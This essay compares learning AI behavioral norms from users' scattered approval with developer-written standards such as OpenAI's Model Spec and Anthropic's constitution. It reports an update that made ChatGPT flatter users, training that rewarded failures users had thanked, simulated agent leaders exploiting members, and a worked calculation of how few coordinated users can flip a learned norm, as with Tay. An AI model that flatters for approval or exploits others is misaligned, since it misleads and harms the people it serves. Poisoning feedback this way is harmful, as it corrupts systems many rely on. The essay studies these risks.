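# Learning behavioral norms from decentralized approval and disapproval during deployment

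## What it means to learn norms from scattered approval and disapproval

Developers usually decide how an AI system should behave before they release it. Some systems keep adjusting after release based on users' reactions, such as thumbs up and down, complaints, corrections, and abandoned conversations. A system that learns behavioral norms this way takes its standard of acceptable behavior from many separate reactions by people nobody selected or instructed.

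Suppose an assistant answers questions in an online gardening forum. A member asks why her tomatoes keep dying, the assistant opens its reply with a joke about serial killers, and several people press thumbs-down. Some weeks later, although no one at the company has written a rule about jokes, the assistant no longer jokes about failed plants with anyone, including members who never saw the exchange and might have laughed.

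Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, define sanctions as utterances or actions that convey social approval or disapproval, so a thumbs-down, a heart emoji and a rebuke all count. On their account, a behavior is a norm when a group's customary pattern of sanctions encourages it or discourages its opposite. One person's objection to a joke is therefore not enough to make a norm, but a forum where strangers reliably object to the same kind of joke has a norm against it, even if no member could state the rule.

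The usual alternative is centralized labels, for which a developer chooses raters to judge model outputs according to its instructions. Leibo and colleagues compare such raters to jurors, who apply the rules they are given regardless of their own preferences. User feedback consists of ordinary users' reactions during deployment. It is explicit when a user presses a button and implicit when the system has to infer the reaction from what the user does next. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, work with one positive kind of implicit feedback, praise, and four negative kinds: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for something the answer left out.

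### The learning cycle

The cycle starts when someone reacts, but most people do not. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google. About 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%) received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and these turns came from 2% of conversations. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that users of Meta's chatbot give a heart reaction to about 0.1% of messages.

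Paid raters judge the answers they are assigned, but users choose when to give feedback, and those who do tend to be very pleased or, more often, very displeased. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system whose raw feedback implied that 34% of its answers were satisfactory, while the corrected estimate was 83%. They took these figures from an earlier filing of their own, so the figures are weak evidence for the size of the gap, though its direction is plausible.

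Users also have different goals than raters do. A rater wants to finish the task according to the guidelines, while the gardener wants her tomatoes to live. A few users praise the model to coax it into harmful tasks, and in one of the two chat collections that Liu and colleagues studied, such users wrote many of the prompts that led to praise.

Next, the system has to tie the reaction to a behavior. A thumbs-down on the tomato answer might concern the joke, the length, or bad advice about watering. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a driver honking, either to scold another driver or to warn of danger. Drivers usually work out which from context, but software often guesses wrong. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a study of chatbots in live use, reports that users seldom approve of an early clarifying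 question but do react to the concrete answer that follows it, so a model trained to predict thumbs learns to score wordy answers above questions. Users also tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, while saying thank you and good night, and the prediction model then attributes the approval to those pleasantries. Raters working under instructions avoid much of this problem because the developer shows them a particular output, or two side by side, and asks a set question about it.

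People also cannot judge what they cannot see. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, trained small language models each night on the day's attempts that a separate, fixed model judged the user had approved. In a simulated shopping task, where the user knew whether the purchase was right, the best version of this method kept four of five models performing close to the level of training on true outcomes for two weeks, after which their performance declined. In a simulated customer-service task, where the customer saw the conversation but not the database behind it, 80% of the attempts the system learned from were failures for which the customer had thanked it. The fixed model had read the customers' words correctly, but the customers did not know that the attempts had failed. Raters can lack information too. An outsider judging the tomato joke would not know that this gardener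 jokes about her dead plants every spring.

An aggregation rule, the simplest being a count, then turns the separate reactions into one training signal or verdict. Developers of larger systems often train a reward model to predict how people would judge an output, then use its scores to train another model. Han and colleagues trained theirs on a million examples of chatbot responses, each labeled by whether it had received a heart. Hearts were so scarce that they raised the share of examples with hearts to 10%. They labeled a response zero if nobody had reacted to it. Vinitsky and colleagues treat silence the opposite way in their simulations, where an agent that could have punished another but did not counts as approving. Since nearly everyone is silent, whether silence counts for or against a behavior can matter more than the reactions themselves.

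Developers make other choices inside the rule. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete model on which suggestions programmers accept. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

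0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is positive only when *p* exceeds 25%. Users supply the acceptances and rejections, but the company decided that one in four was good enough.

Whether the people reacting know one another matters most at this stage. A developer that hires raters knows how many it hired and can have several judge the same item separately. But forum members may argue about the joke in another thread and then come to react to it together, and one member may hold several accounts.

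The fourth step is to update the assistant's behavior. In preference training, the developer changes the model's internal weights so that approved outputs become more likely and disapproved ones less likely. The developer could instead add a line to the assistant's standing prompt ("no jokes about dead plants") or store a memory that the assistant retrieves when a similar question comes up. A change to the weights is harder to read and undo than a line in a prompt, and it may affect other behavior. For example, training against one sort of joke could make the assistant more solemn about everything. Leibo and colleagues associate prompts with explicit norms, which people can state as rules, and weight changes with implicit norms, such as how close to stand to someone, which people recognize but cannot put into agreed words.

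The same methods can process raters' labels and users' reactions, and developers commonly mix the two. Han and colleagues gave a helpfulness score based on expert annotators a weight of 0.7 and a safety score a weight of 0.3, then added the score based on users' heart reactions at 0.1 in one version and 0.3 in another. Developers decide separately whom an update affects. A memory can apply to one user or one forum, whereas a change to the model's shared weights affects everyone who uses it.

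The last step is to release the updated model. According to Jackson and colleagues, most language model providers train on fixed datasets or paid labels and release a new model every few months, while their own team needs about two hours to release a new version and collect the next batch of reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports new versions of Cursor's coding agent as often as every five hours, each released after automated tests. At that pace, users soon react to behavior that earlier reactions produced, which cannot happen with a fixed set of labels.

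Speed also leaves less time to notice a mistake. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a system could learn a new norm at once but wait to apply it until it has passed tests. They connect this precaution with Tay, a chatbot that a group of users coordinated to corrupt in 2016. But tests can miss problems. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal. The update passed the company's checks but made the model markedly more flattering, and OpenAI began to withdraw it after three days. The company thinks the thumbs data probably contributed, along with other simultaneous changes.

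### Liking, approval and right

Suppose the system correctly concludes that the thumbs-downs were about the joke. That feedback is still consistent with several lessons, so the system could learn that this gardener dislikes such jokes, that the forum disapproves of them, or that it is wrong to joke with someone who is upset.

Disapproval that reflects personal taste is the easiest to handle. If one user dislikes the assistant's jokes, it can stop joking with her and keep joking with everyone else. Problems arise when it applies one person's taste to the whole forum.

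A group's approval can reflect what members think others expect, as well as their own preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes personal normative beliefs (what someone thinks people ought to do) from normative expectations (what someone thinks *others* think people ought to do). Often only the expectations affect behavior, and they can be mistaken. In one survey it describes, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. If forum members press thumbs-down because they assume other members are stricter than they are, the assistant will learn a norm that few of them privately hold and help sustain it.

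What is right can differ from both a group's norms and an individual's approval. Groups have sustained norms that discriminate against women and minorities, and a system that learned faithfully from their approval and disapproval would have learned those norms too. People can also approve of things that are bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions received thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was also above average where the transcript showed that the user had adopted a false belief. It was well below average where users had acted or judged against their own values, and these users often expressed regret. People seem able to disapprove of a harm once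 they notice it, but a false belief is hard to notice for the person who holds it. The data do not show how the same users would have rated a better answer, so they are evidence about what gets approval rather than a clean test of what people prefer.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes the general point that the preferences people reveal through their choices may be misinformed, harmful or adapted to their circumstances. A system meant to learn what is right therefore needs some standard besides people's approval and disapproval, and people disagree about who should set it.

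### A worked example

Suppose the forum has 10,000 users, and 2% of them react to the assistant's jokes about dead plants, with 140 against and 60 for. Under a simple majority rule, the assistant stops making them. If another hundred users, 1% of the forum, then agree to press thumbs-up because they enjoy the jokes or enjoy mischief, the count becomes 160 for and 140 against, and the jokes return.

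Eighty-one extra approvals would have been enough, because honest disapprovals outnumbered honest approvals by only 80. In general, if a share *r* of *N* users react and a share *d* of those disapprove, with *d* above one half, a coordinated group needs just over *Nr*(2*d* − 1) extra approvals to overturn the result. Here that is 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.4 = 80. The forum's size protects it much less than one might expect, because the margin depends on how many people react and how lopsided their reactions are. With the same split and a reaction rate of 0.5%, 21 people could overturn the result.

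The honest count may also be misleading. Suppose that people who dislike the jokes are five times as likely to react as people who like them. The 140 objectors then represent about 3,200 users and the 60 supporters about 6,800, so the original verdict was wrong and the hundred conspirators accidentally corrected it. The same count could also come from a forum where most members dislike the jokes. In experiments with simulated feedback, Morandi and Viswanathan could estimate true satisfaction to within 4 to 13 percentage points when they had outside information about how often each kind of reaction arrives. Without it, their statistical models were off by 22 to 33 points.

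In real systems, a single behavior is rarely decided by a vote. A reward model combines these reactions with millions of others, and a helpfulness or safety score may outweigh the result. The same hundred people might therefore have less effect, or might change behavior they never thought about.

### The competing views

Leibo and colleagues would let communities teach their own assistants through everyday approval and disapproval, because appropriate behavior depends on local context that a central authority lacks. Others think the developer should write down the standard and remain responsible for interpreting users' reactions, a view visible in OpenAI's account of its 2025 mistake. Critics of training on approval argue that it teaches systems to please people, whoever gives the approval. Still others would keep the crowd's reactions but replace the raw count with a rule that is harder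 to game, such as one that gives extra weight to agreement between people who usually disagree.

These camps disagree about values, and also about questions that evidence can help settle: how much the learner can infer from a reaction about the behavior that prompted it, how few people can corrupt the signal, whether a better aggregation rule can stop them, and how the learned norms change once the system starts to influence the people who judge it.

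## The case for letting communities teach AI systems their norms

Leibo and colleagues, most of them researchers at Google DeepMind, make the fullest case for learning norms from communities. They doubt that people share some deep objective that an able enough AI system could discover and serve, which they think much alignment work assumes. People disagree about fundamental values even after hearing one another out, yet they mostly manage to live together because courts, legislatures, customs and manners settle conflicts or prevent them. A shared sense of what is appropriate serves the same purpose.

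Leibo and colleagues see a single chatbot for everyone as a political problem. However its developer decides it should behave, some groups would have preferred something else, and society has to keep those groups from fighting over the decision or withdrawing from common life. The researchers would rather have many AI systems, each learning how to behave from the people who use it.

### Conventions, sanctions and norms

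Their theory builds norms out of conventions and sanctions. A convention is a pattern of behavior that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. English speakers answer the phone with "hello" because other English speakers do, and another word would serve as well. To test whether someone's habit is conventional, the authors imagine editing her memories so that everyone she ever heard answer a phone said "duck duck duck". Write *o* for the situation (a ringing phone), *a* for the old greeting, *a′* for the new one, *m* for her real memories and *m′* for the edited ones. In slightly simplified notation, she is sensitive to convention if

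*p*(*a* | *o*, *m′*) < *p*(*a* | *o*, *m*) and *p*(*a* | *o*, *m′*) < *p*(*a′* | *o*, *m′*).

The editing makes her less likely to say "hello", and "duck duck duck" becomes the more likely greeting. The more memories the editor changes, the more likely she should be to switch. A carpenter's way of cutting a joint fails the test if she uses it because the joint holds.

The test for sanctions is similar. Someone is sensitive to disapproval if adding it to her memory of an act, even someone else's, makes her less likely to act that way herself. In standard reinforcement learning, a learner changes after receiving a reward or penalty, but here she can learn from hearsay. A woman who hears her friends condemn a president's conduct learns what they expect of presidents, though she will never be one. People also have to learn which acts express disapproval. The anthropologist Jean Briggs, living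 with Inuit hosts in northern Canada, missed repeated warnings that she was showing too much emotion, so her hosts had to give stronger ones.

Norms arise once strangers' approval and disapproval become conventional. Their content can be arbitrary and still matter greatly to people. Religious dissenters in Russia accepted persecution over whether to make the sign of the cross with two fingers or three. A newcomer could not have worked out which was correct by reasoning about harm or benefit, and would have had to watch how people reacted. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that groups with established norms tend to keep them and that newcomers adopt them if they can tell which acts are sanctions and think enough like the existing members. A community's AI system would be a newcomer, so the proposal depends on its meeting both conditions.

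Laws and proverbs are explicit norms, while tipping is largely implicit, since no agreed formula covers every restaurant. The two kinds can conflict, as when a sign sets the limit at 65 miles per hour and other drivers honk at anyone who obeys it. The authors think proverbs guide behavior poorly because they must be short enough to remember, which leaves no room for exceptions. With practice, though, an explicit rule can become a habit. People who at first obey a new law only when the police are near may later obey it when alone.

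### Why a central rulebook falls short

What is appropriate depends on the place, a person's role and who else is present. Leibo and colleagues imagine a phone with two apps that run on the same model, one labeled for technical support and the other for comedy writing. A user who complained about jokes in the comedy app would get little sympathy. Standards also change, sometimes quickly. In experiments they cite, a minority that held to a new convention converted its whole group once it passed about 25% of the members.

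Proponents of community teaching argue that no central author can keep up with every community's norms. A company would have to know thousands of small settings, many with norms that even their members cannot state. If it writes one standard for all of them, the system will tend to sound like a corporate helpline, because bland language offends the fewest people. Automated filters that lack local knowledge can also mistake playful insults for abuse. In one study they cite, software often gave high toxicity scores to drag queens' posts that used insults playfully.

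People constantly teach one another norms. Children of two and three can infer a norm from a single observation and will object when somebody breaks it. Leibo and colleagues compare sanctioning to an API, an interface through which separate programs communicate. They call it a "universal API" because both people and suitably designed machines can use it. If a machine can recognize praise and rebuke, it can learn norms from the signals people already give each other.

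In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the computer scientists Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reach a related conclusion from the economics of contracts. No employer can write instructions for every situation an employee will meet. Employees fill the gaps by looking to outside laws and customs, but these have gaps too, which courts and communities keep filling as cases arise. An AI agent therefore has to predict, when it acts, how its community would judge the act. The essay calls this ability normative competence, which involves detecting sanctions, attributing them to particular behaviors, and adjusting.

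This reasoning is most convincing for norms that nobody can state or that changed recently. It is weaker for other norms because, as Leibo and colleagues grant, much of what chatbots lack is information about who is asking and where, which a developer could supply in the prompt. A model told that it is answering in a gardening forum can guess much of what its members expect before any of them gives feedback.

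### The proposed design

Suppose the gardening forum adopts the plan, called decentralized post-training. A company supplies a base model and stays responsible for its fundamental safety, ethical and legal safeguards. The forum copies either the base model or a version that another hobby forum has already adapted, so the family of models branches like a tree. The forum can then adapt its copy through the prompt, stored memories or retraining. Leibo and colleagues cite evidence that small, well-chosen datasets can be enough for retraining, and they expect communities to produce good ones.

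From then on, the assistant learns from members' sanctions, meaning the praise and scolding they direct at it or at one another. If a longtime member tells a new one that nobody here recommends peat, the assistant can learn not to recommend it without first making that mistake. A feedback button would miss most of this, so the proposed system would use software that detects approval and disapproval in ordinary language, along with the forum's records of what moderators have banned people for. The assistant would learn continuously from all users, but it would apply what it learned from one group to another only if the two had something in common. Anyone who deliberately built a norm into the system would disclose it.

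Watching members correct each other could help an assistant that gets too few button presses, but the assistant would also have more to interpret. Norms often depend on role. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a man who jokes about his own father and is offended when a friend agrees too heartily. An assistant that sees gardeners tease each other about dead tomatoes still has to work out whether it may join in.

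In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can learn a group's norms as newcomers. The newcomer debated hard multiple-choice questions with two established agents, who shared their reasoning only if the newcomer followed a hidden rule, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". Otherwise they answered "No response." The newcomer could also watch them talk to each other. With only a memory of its last ten debates, it rarely found the rule and answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly. Even a version that used Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, mostly failed to follow the rule.

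The newcomer did much better with an extra component that studied the established agents' messages and edited the newcomer's to match, though success varied widely with the kind of rule and the model. Wynn and colleagues then gave the established agents personal quirks that nobody enforced, and the newcomer copied these along with the rule. When the researchers capped its answers at 200 words and chose quirks that used up much of that limit, such as opening with a sonnet, it still copied them. With the strongest model, both accuracy and rule-following fell by more than half. Young children, by contrast, copy fewer pointless actions when copying puts them at a disadvantage.

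These conditions were deliberately hard. The rules were meaningless so that the models could not rely on what they already knew. The sanction revealed almost nothing, whereas forum members usually hint at what annoyed them. The newcomer also learned only from text it was given, with no retraining. But real communities have arbitrary norms and often punish with silence, and an assistant that cannot tell a norm from a habit could end up imitating the community's most talkative member.

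### Many centers of authority

Communities would share authority over AI systems with individuals, companies and governments. Leibo and colleagues take this idea, called polycentric governance, from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how groups manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation water. In a polycentric system, many bodies with partial authority make rules, apply them and settle disputes. Individuals would adjust their own assistants within limits, forums and app makers would adapt theirs to a setting, companies that supply base models would set terms for everyone who builds on them, and governments would regulate them all. Ostrom also found that successful groups punish in graduated steps, starting lightly. An assistant that gave a mild reminder and a ban the same weight would miss this difference in severity.

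Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast have a theory of how such an order can last without police. According to the essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compliance is the easy part, because people avoid whatever others reliably punish. It is harder to get ordinary people to take on the burden of punishing, and to punish the same things. They need a shared way to classify acts as punishable, which may be a court or just custom. Medieval Iceland had courts but no executive to enforce their judgments. An elected "law speaker" recited the law and had final authority over its content. Victims collected the fines themselves or sold the right to somebody stronger.

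Iceland is better evidence for decentralized enforcement than for decentralized rule-making. Hadfield and her co-authors think small bands of foragers could talk their way to agreement on what to punish, but that larger and more varied groups run into gaps and conflicts and come to need an identifiable body to resolve them. Ten thousand gardeners who disagree about jokes may well be such a group. An assistant that averages their reactions will produce an answer even where no norm exists. A moderator could instead make a ruling, give reasons and face the members' complaints.

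Recent proposals develop the upper layers. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other institutions, call for community customization, continual adaptation and many legitimate centers of oversight. They want AI systems to help people flourish, and they see community control partly as a guard against paternalism. They argue that users may authorize a system to hold them to their own higher goals, but nobody else should choose those goals for them. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes registers of frontier models and of autonomous agents, and regulatory markets in which private regulators compete under government supervision.

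Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues are more cautious in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report for the Australian government. An organization that runs all the agents can govern them directly, and several organizations that share an environment can agree on rules. On the open internet, they write, governance emerges from many separate centers, if it emerges at all, and failures appear at the scale of whole populations. An assistant confined to one forum would face fewer of these problems than an agent that buys, sells and negotiates across many.

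### Free riders, extremists and the cost of leaving

A forum's assistant is a public good because every member can use it and one member's use leaves no less for the rest. Leibo and colleagues expect people to use it without contributing, as often happens with public goods. Suppose a correction takes a member ten seconds to write and spares each of 10,000 members a tenth of a second of irritation. Together the members are spared 1,000 seconds, but the writer spends ten seconds and is spared only a tenth of a second herself. The low feedback rates in live systems fit this reasoning, though people may also stay silent because they have no complaint.

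According to Leibo and colleagues, members rebuke others partly because they gain something from it. Rebuking someone takes time and sometimes ends friendships, so members who do it show that they belong and deserve trust. But the same motive can distort what the assistant learns. Leibo and colleagues describe how people on social media share outrage to affirm their identity, with almost no effort or risk, until a pile-on creates an illusion of unanimity. A forum that relies on this motive may get plenty of sanctions, but mostly from the members most eager to display their loyalty.

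Extremists can also use the design. The authors mention a social network that might instruct its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. They see no single answer to whether the base model's provider should prevent this, and suggest that many affected groups help draw up a policy. Their theory cannot settle the question, because they accept that groups have regarded slavery and other abhorrent practices as appropriate. The limit has to come from a higher layer, and whoever sets it will impose a standard that the community rejects. Under decentralization, central authorities therefore make fewer decisions, but they still make some of the hardest ones.

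Leibo and colleagues also hope that people will leave communities whose norms they dislike. They draw on the economist Charles Tiebout, who argued that residents get better public services when they can move to the town whose mix of services suits them. Forums would likewise compete for members, and one that tolerated harmful discrimination would attract few. They concede that this may not work, because Tiebout assumed that residents can move freely, while a gardener who leaves a forum after ten years cannot bring along the friends she made there.

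Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, show why the threat of leaving loses force in large groups. In the simplest version of their model, *m* members, including a leader, share a fixed cost *κ* equally. If one member leaves, the leader's share rises from *κ*/*m* to *κ*/(*m* − 1), an increase of *κ*/[*m*(*m* − 1)]. When the cost is 100, losing one of five members costs the leader 5 per round, and losing one of fifty costs about 0.04. Now let the leader gain *d* per round by exploiting one member, who cannot leave for *L* rounds and then notices and leaves with probability *α*. If the game continues after each round with probability *δ*, the leader has reason to behave only when

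*αδ*<sup>*L*</sup>*κ* / [*m*(*m* − 1)] ≥ *d*(1 − *δ*<sup>*L*</sup>).

With *κ* = 100, *d* = 1, *α* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.9, the threat of leaving restrains the leader of a group of up to 21 if members can leave after one round. If they have to stay for ten rounds, it works only in groups of up to 5. A forum owner who controls the assistant is in a roughly similar position, and old friendships can keep members from leaving much as a long lock-in does. The model assumes that members leave one at a time and are not replaced. A mass departure, a damaged reputation or a law could restrain the leaders of much larger groups.

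The researchers also ran ten simulations with 30 language-model agents each. Several competing groups formed repeatedly, as polycentric theory would suggest, but they did not last. Agents joined large groups because shared costs were lower there, but leaders exploited the members, who then left and formed new groups. In identical situations, GPT-6 Sol exploited members more often than the smaller GPT-6 Luna. So members' leaving put some pressure on leaders, but how leaders used their power also depended on which model led.

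### Judging the teachers

A system that learns from everyone can learn from saboteurs, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did. Besides delaying the release of new norms, Leibo and colleagues would have the system judge whether a user is a credible teacher of a norm before learning it from them. They also want developers to stress-test the system against coordinated attacks. One suggestion is for the assistant to rate its users privately and use the ratings to decide how much weight to give their reactions.

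Each of these precautions gives up some of what made the approach attractive. A credibility check needs a way to recognize sincere members, and the obvious sign is agreement with existing norms. But reformers disagree with those norms too, so a strict check may exclude them along with saboteurs. Delay leaves the assistant following old standards after the community's have changed. A forum could reasonably accept that lag for a norm about insults but not for one about current slang. The authors give no method for measuring credibility, so their answer is a list of requirements that a working system would still have to meet.

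### Machines that rebuke people, and each other

AI systems can also sanction people. Leibo and colleagues note that chatbots already do this when they refuse a request, challenge its premise or explain why a phrase may hurt. They can imagine an artificial teacher that corrects disruptive children, if its designers get right when, how severely and how often it does so. If a companion chatbot doesn't object to a user's extremist jokes, the user may conclude that such jokes are acceptable, and if it replies with similar jokes, the user may conclude that they are normal. For this reason, they want companion systems to represent the norms of the wider society as well as their user's tastes.

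They worry that this could lead to a government ordering every chatbot to scold citizens for rudeness. They find that prospect close to dystopian, though they acknowledge that democratic governments campaign against smoking and that other societies might welcome the scolding. They conclude that two-way sanctioning needs, at a minimum, a robust system for deciding what machines may rebuke people for.

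The essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute goes further and argues that AI agents *should* help to punish. If merchants shun a supplier who ignores court orders, suppliers have a reason to obey the courts. That reason weakens if the merchants are replaced with agents that consider only price and quality. Knowing when to join in is difficult, however. In one of the essay's examples, a purchasing agent's supplier is accused of not paying taxes, in one version by many people on social media and in another by a lower court's ruling. An agent that treated the two alike would punish suppliers because of rumors, and it could do so to thousands of them at once.

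Machines may also come to sanction one another, which Leibo and colleagues suggest they could do by restricting access to data, computing power or network connections. If machines copy norms imperfectly, and some norms help them communicate better than others, those norms can evolve without people choosing them. Leibo and colleagues warn that these norms could become detached from human values if people have no way to sanction the machines. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) adds that norms controlling access to resources may create implicit hierarchies and forms of discrimination that outsiders cannot easily detect.

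Early evidence suggests that AI agents correct each other. *Emergent decentralized regulation in a purely synthetic society* (2026) examined posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents only, and used a fixed list of words to score how strongly each post told others what to do. The more directive the post, the more often other agents replied with corrections. These replies form a pattern of disapproval, and Leibo and colleagues define norms as made up of such patterns. The study does not establish that the corrected agents changed their behavior, and agents trained on human writing may simply be repeating how people respond when strangers tell them what to do. Leibo and colleagues also think machine-only societies are unlikely on Earth because human institutions are so entrenched, and they expect people and machines to live in shared societies.

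## The case for a written standard set by the developer

Under the opposite arrangement, a named body, usually the developer, writes down how the system should behave. Trained raters or other models judge outputs against that text, and users' reactions serve as evidence that something may be wrong. A thousand thumbs-downs on the tomato joke would be a reason to examine the joke and perhaps revise the rule on humor, but they would not by themselves make the joke inappropriate.

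The two best-known texts of this kind are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. OpenAI first published the Spec in 2024 and announced its current version in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the five values on which the Spec rests: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

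Because these values often conflict, OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. In the version that OpenAI (2025) published the previous October, nobody outside the company can override "root" rules, such as the ban on helping to build weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's own adjustable rules rank next, followed by the instructions of businesses that build on the model, those of users, and finally guidelines that context alone can displace. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

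Anthropic relies more on character and judgment. It published a set of instructions in 2023, but Claude struggled to apply them to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) replaced those instructions. It describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and keeps a few hard constraints, including a ban on helping with biological weapons.

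### What the laboratories do with users' reactions

OpenAI uses reactions both to train models and to revise the Spec. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025, OpenAI said it starts from the Spec's principles and uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to teach models how to apply them. It concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists public complaints and confusion among the usual reasons for revising the text. The current Spec, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, warns that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails in the cases where people most need its abilities.

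Revising a written standard after complaints is consistent with the case for having one. Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings fits that case less well, because OpenAI sets the principle but users' ratings help determine what counts as following it. OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy when the 2025 update made ChatGPT more sycophantic.

In the preface to *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic calls the document the "final authority" on its vision for Claude and says it aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with it. Under that policy, users' ratings could help Anthropic find where Claude falls short, but they could not justify behavior that conflicts with the constitution. The policy leaves open how much ratings should count where the constitution is vague.

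### Raters as jurors

A written standard is supposed to get raters to apply the developer's guidelines rather than their own preferences. Leibo and colleagues compare raters with jurors. A juror in a theft trial may think the law is too harsh, but the judge asks only whether the defendant took the goods. Likewise, a rater who loves dark humor should mark the tomato joke down if the guidelines rule out joking with someone who is upset.

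A written standard makes the labels easier to interpret. Users who disagree about a joke may just have different tastes, but if two raters disagree about whether it breaks a rule, either one of them has made a mistake or the rule is unclear. The developer can then correct the rater or rewrite the rule.

In practice, written instructions can still leave raters relying on personal taste. *Appropriateness is all you need!* (Kempt, Lavie and Nagel, 2023) describes how Google trained its early chatbot LaMDA. Paid raters gave yes-or-no judgments on whether a reply made sense, was specific to the conversation, and was interesting, meaning that it would catch someone's attention. A rater can apply a rule about making sense much as a juror would, but has to use personal taste to decide what is interesting.

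Comparing raters to jurors also makes the developer's process look fairer than it is. Courts draw jurors from the community, and jurors hear both sides and deliberate before deciding. A developer, by contrast, hires its raters, writes their instructions and often has each judge alone. Raters can therefore make a standard more consistent without making it more legitimate.

A model can also rank responses in place of human raters. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses its constitution to produce training examples and rank responses. The ranking then depends on the model's interpretation of the constitution instead of a rater's taste.

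### A text that people can check

OpenAI argues that a public target helps people tell whether a behavior is "a bug or a feature". When ChatGPT flattered users, critics could point to a rule that it broke. If a forum's assistant grew more flattering because members kept rewarding flattery, critics could still call the behavior bad, but they would find it harder to call it a malfunction.

Outsiders can also test models against the text. *SpecEval* (2025) examined whether models follow their developers' published specifications and found significant gaps. In March 2026, OpenAI released its own suite of tests (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a few examples each. OpenAI reports that its models have improved on these tests over time, though it attributes a small part of the improvement to judging older models by newer rules. The company wrote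 both the standard and the tests, so the external work matters more for accountability.

Models can depart from the Spec because OpenAI writes it up to about three months ahead of their behavior and because training cannot cover every situation. A model can also learn the right answer for the wrong reason and then behave differently in an unfamiliar case. Users can therefore see what the developer intends from a published standard, but they need separate evidence of what the system does.

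Readers must also be able to understand the text. Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude and chose precision over accessibility. In an article excerpted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany objects that if Anthropic expects the public to find the document inaccessible, it should have produced a version that suits them better. Standards for writing and checking such texts are also immature. In their November 2026 review, *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues found little independent guidance for developers.

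### Who answers for it

Nobody writes the norms that a system learns from scattered reactions, so nobody has to defend them. The constitution has named lead authors. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Spec, dozens have contributed text, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final version. Critics therefore know whom to address, and they can see what changed. Mowshowitz compared the 2025 and 2026 versions of the Spec and noticed that OpenAI had removed the sections "Love humanity" and "Be curious". OpenAI described this as retiring style guidance, and Mowshowitz objected that loving humanity is not a matter of style.

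But OpenAI does not have to act on such an objection. One of its three stated goals for the Spec is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm, which may lead it to write rules that differ from those users or the public would choose. Users can complain or move to a competitor. Leibo and colleagues hope the same remedy will discipline communities, and it has similar limits here.

### Protections that do not depend on the count

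A written rule can protect people who would lose a vote. Suppose the gardening assistant starts making jokes about a religious group to which 100 of the forum's 10,000 members belong. If 2% of the other 9,900 members press thumbs-up, the jokes get 198 approvals. Even if all 100 members of the group press thumbs-down, approvals outnumber disapprovals by 98. If the developer had written a rule against demeaning jokes about religious groups, the count would not matter.

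OpenAI's red-line principles, which the company left unchanged in 2026, work this way for graver harms by ruling out the use of its models for persecution, mass surveillance, or the targeted exclusion of people. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, personalization and localization may not override anything above guideline level, except to comply with the law.

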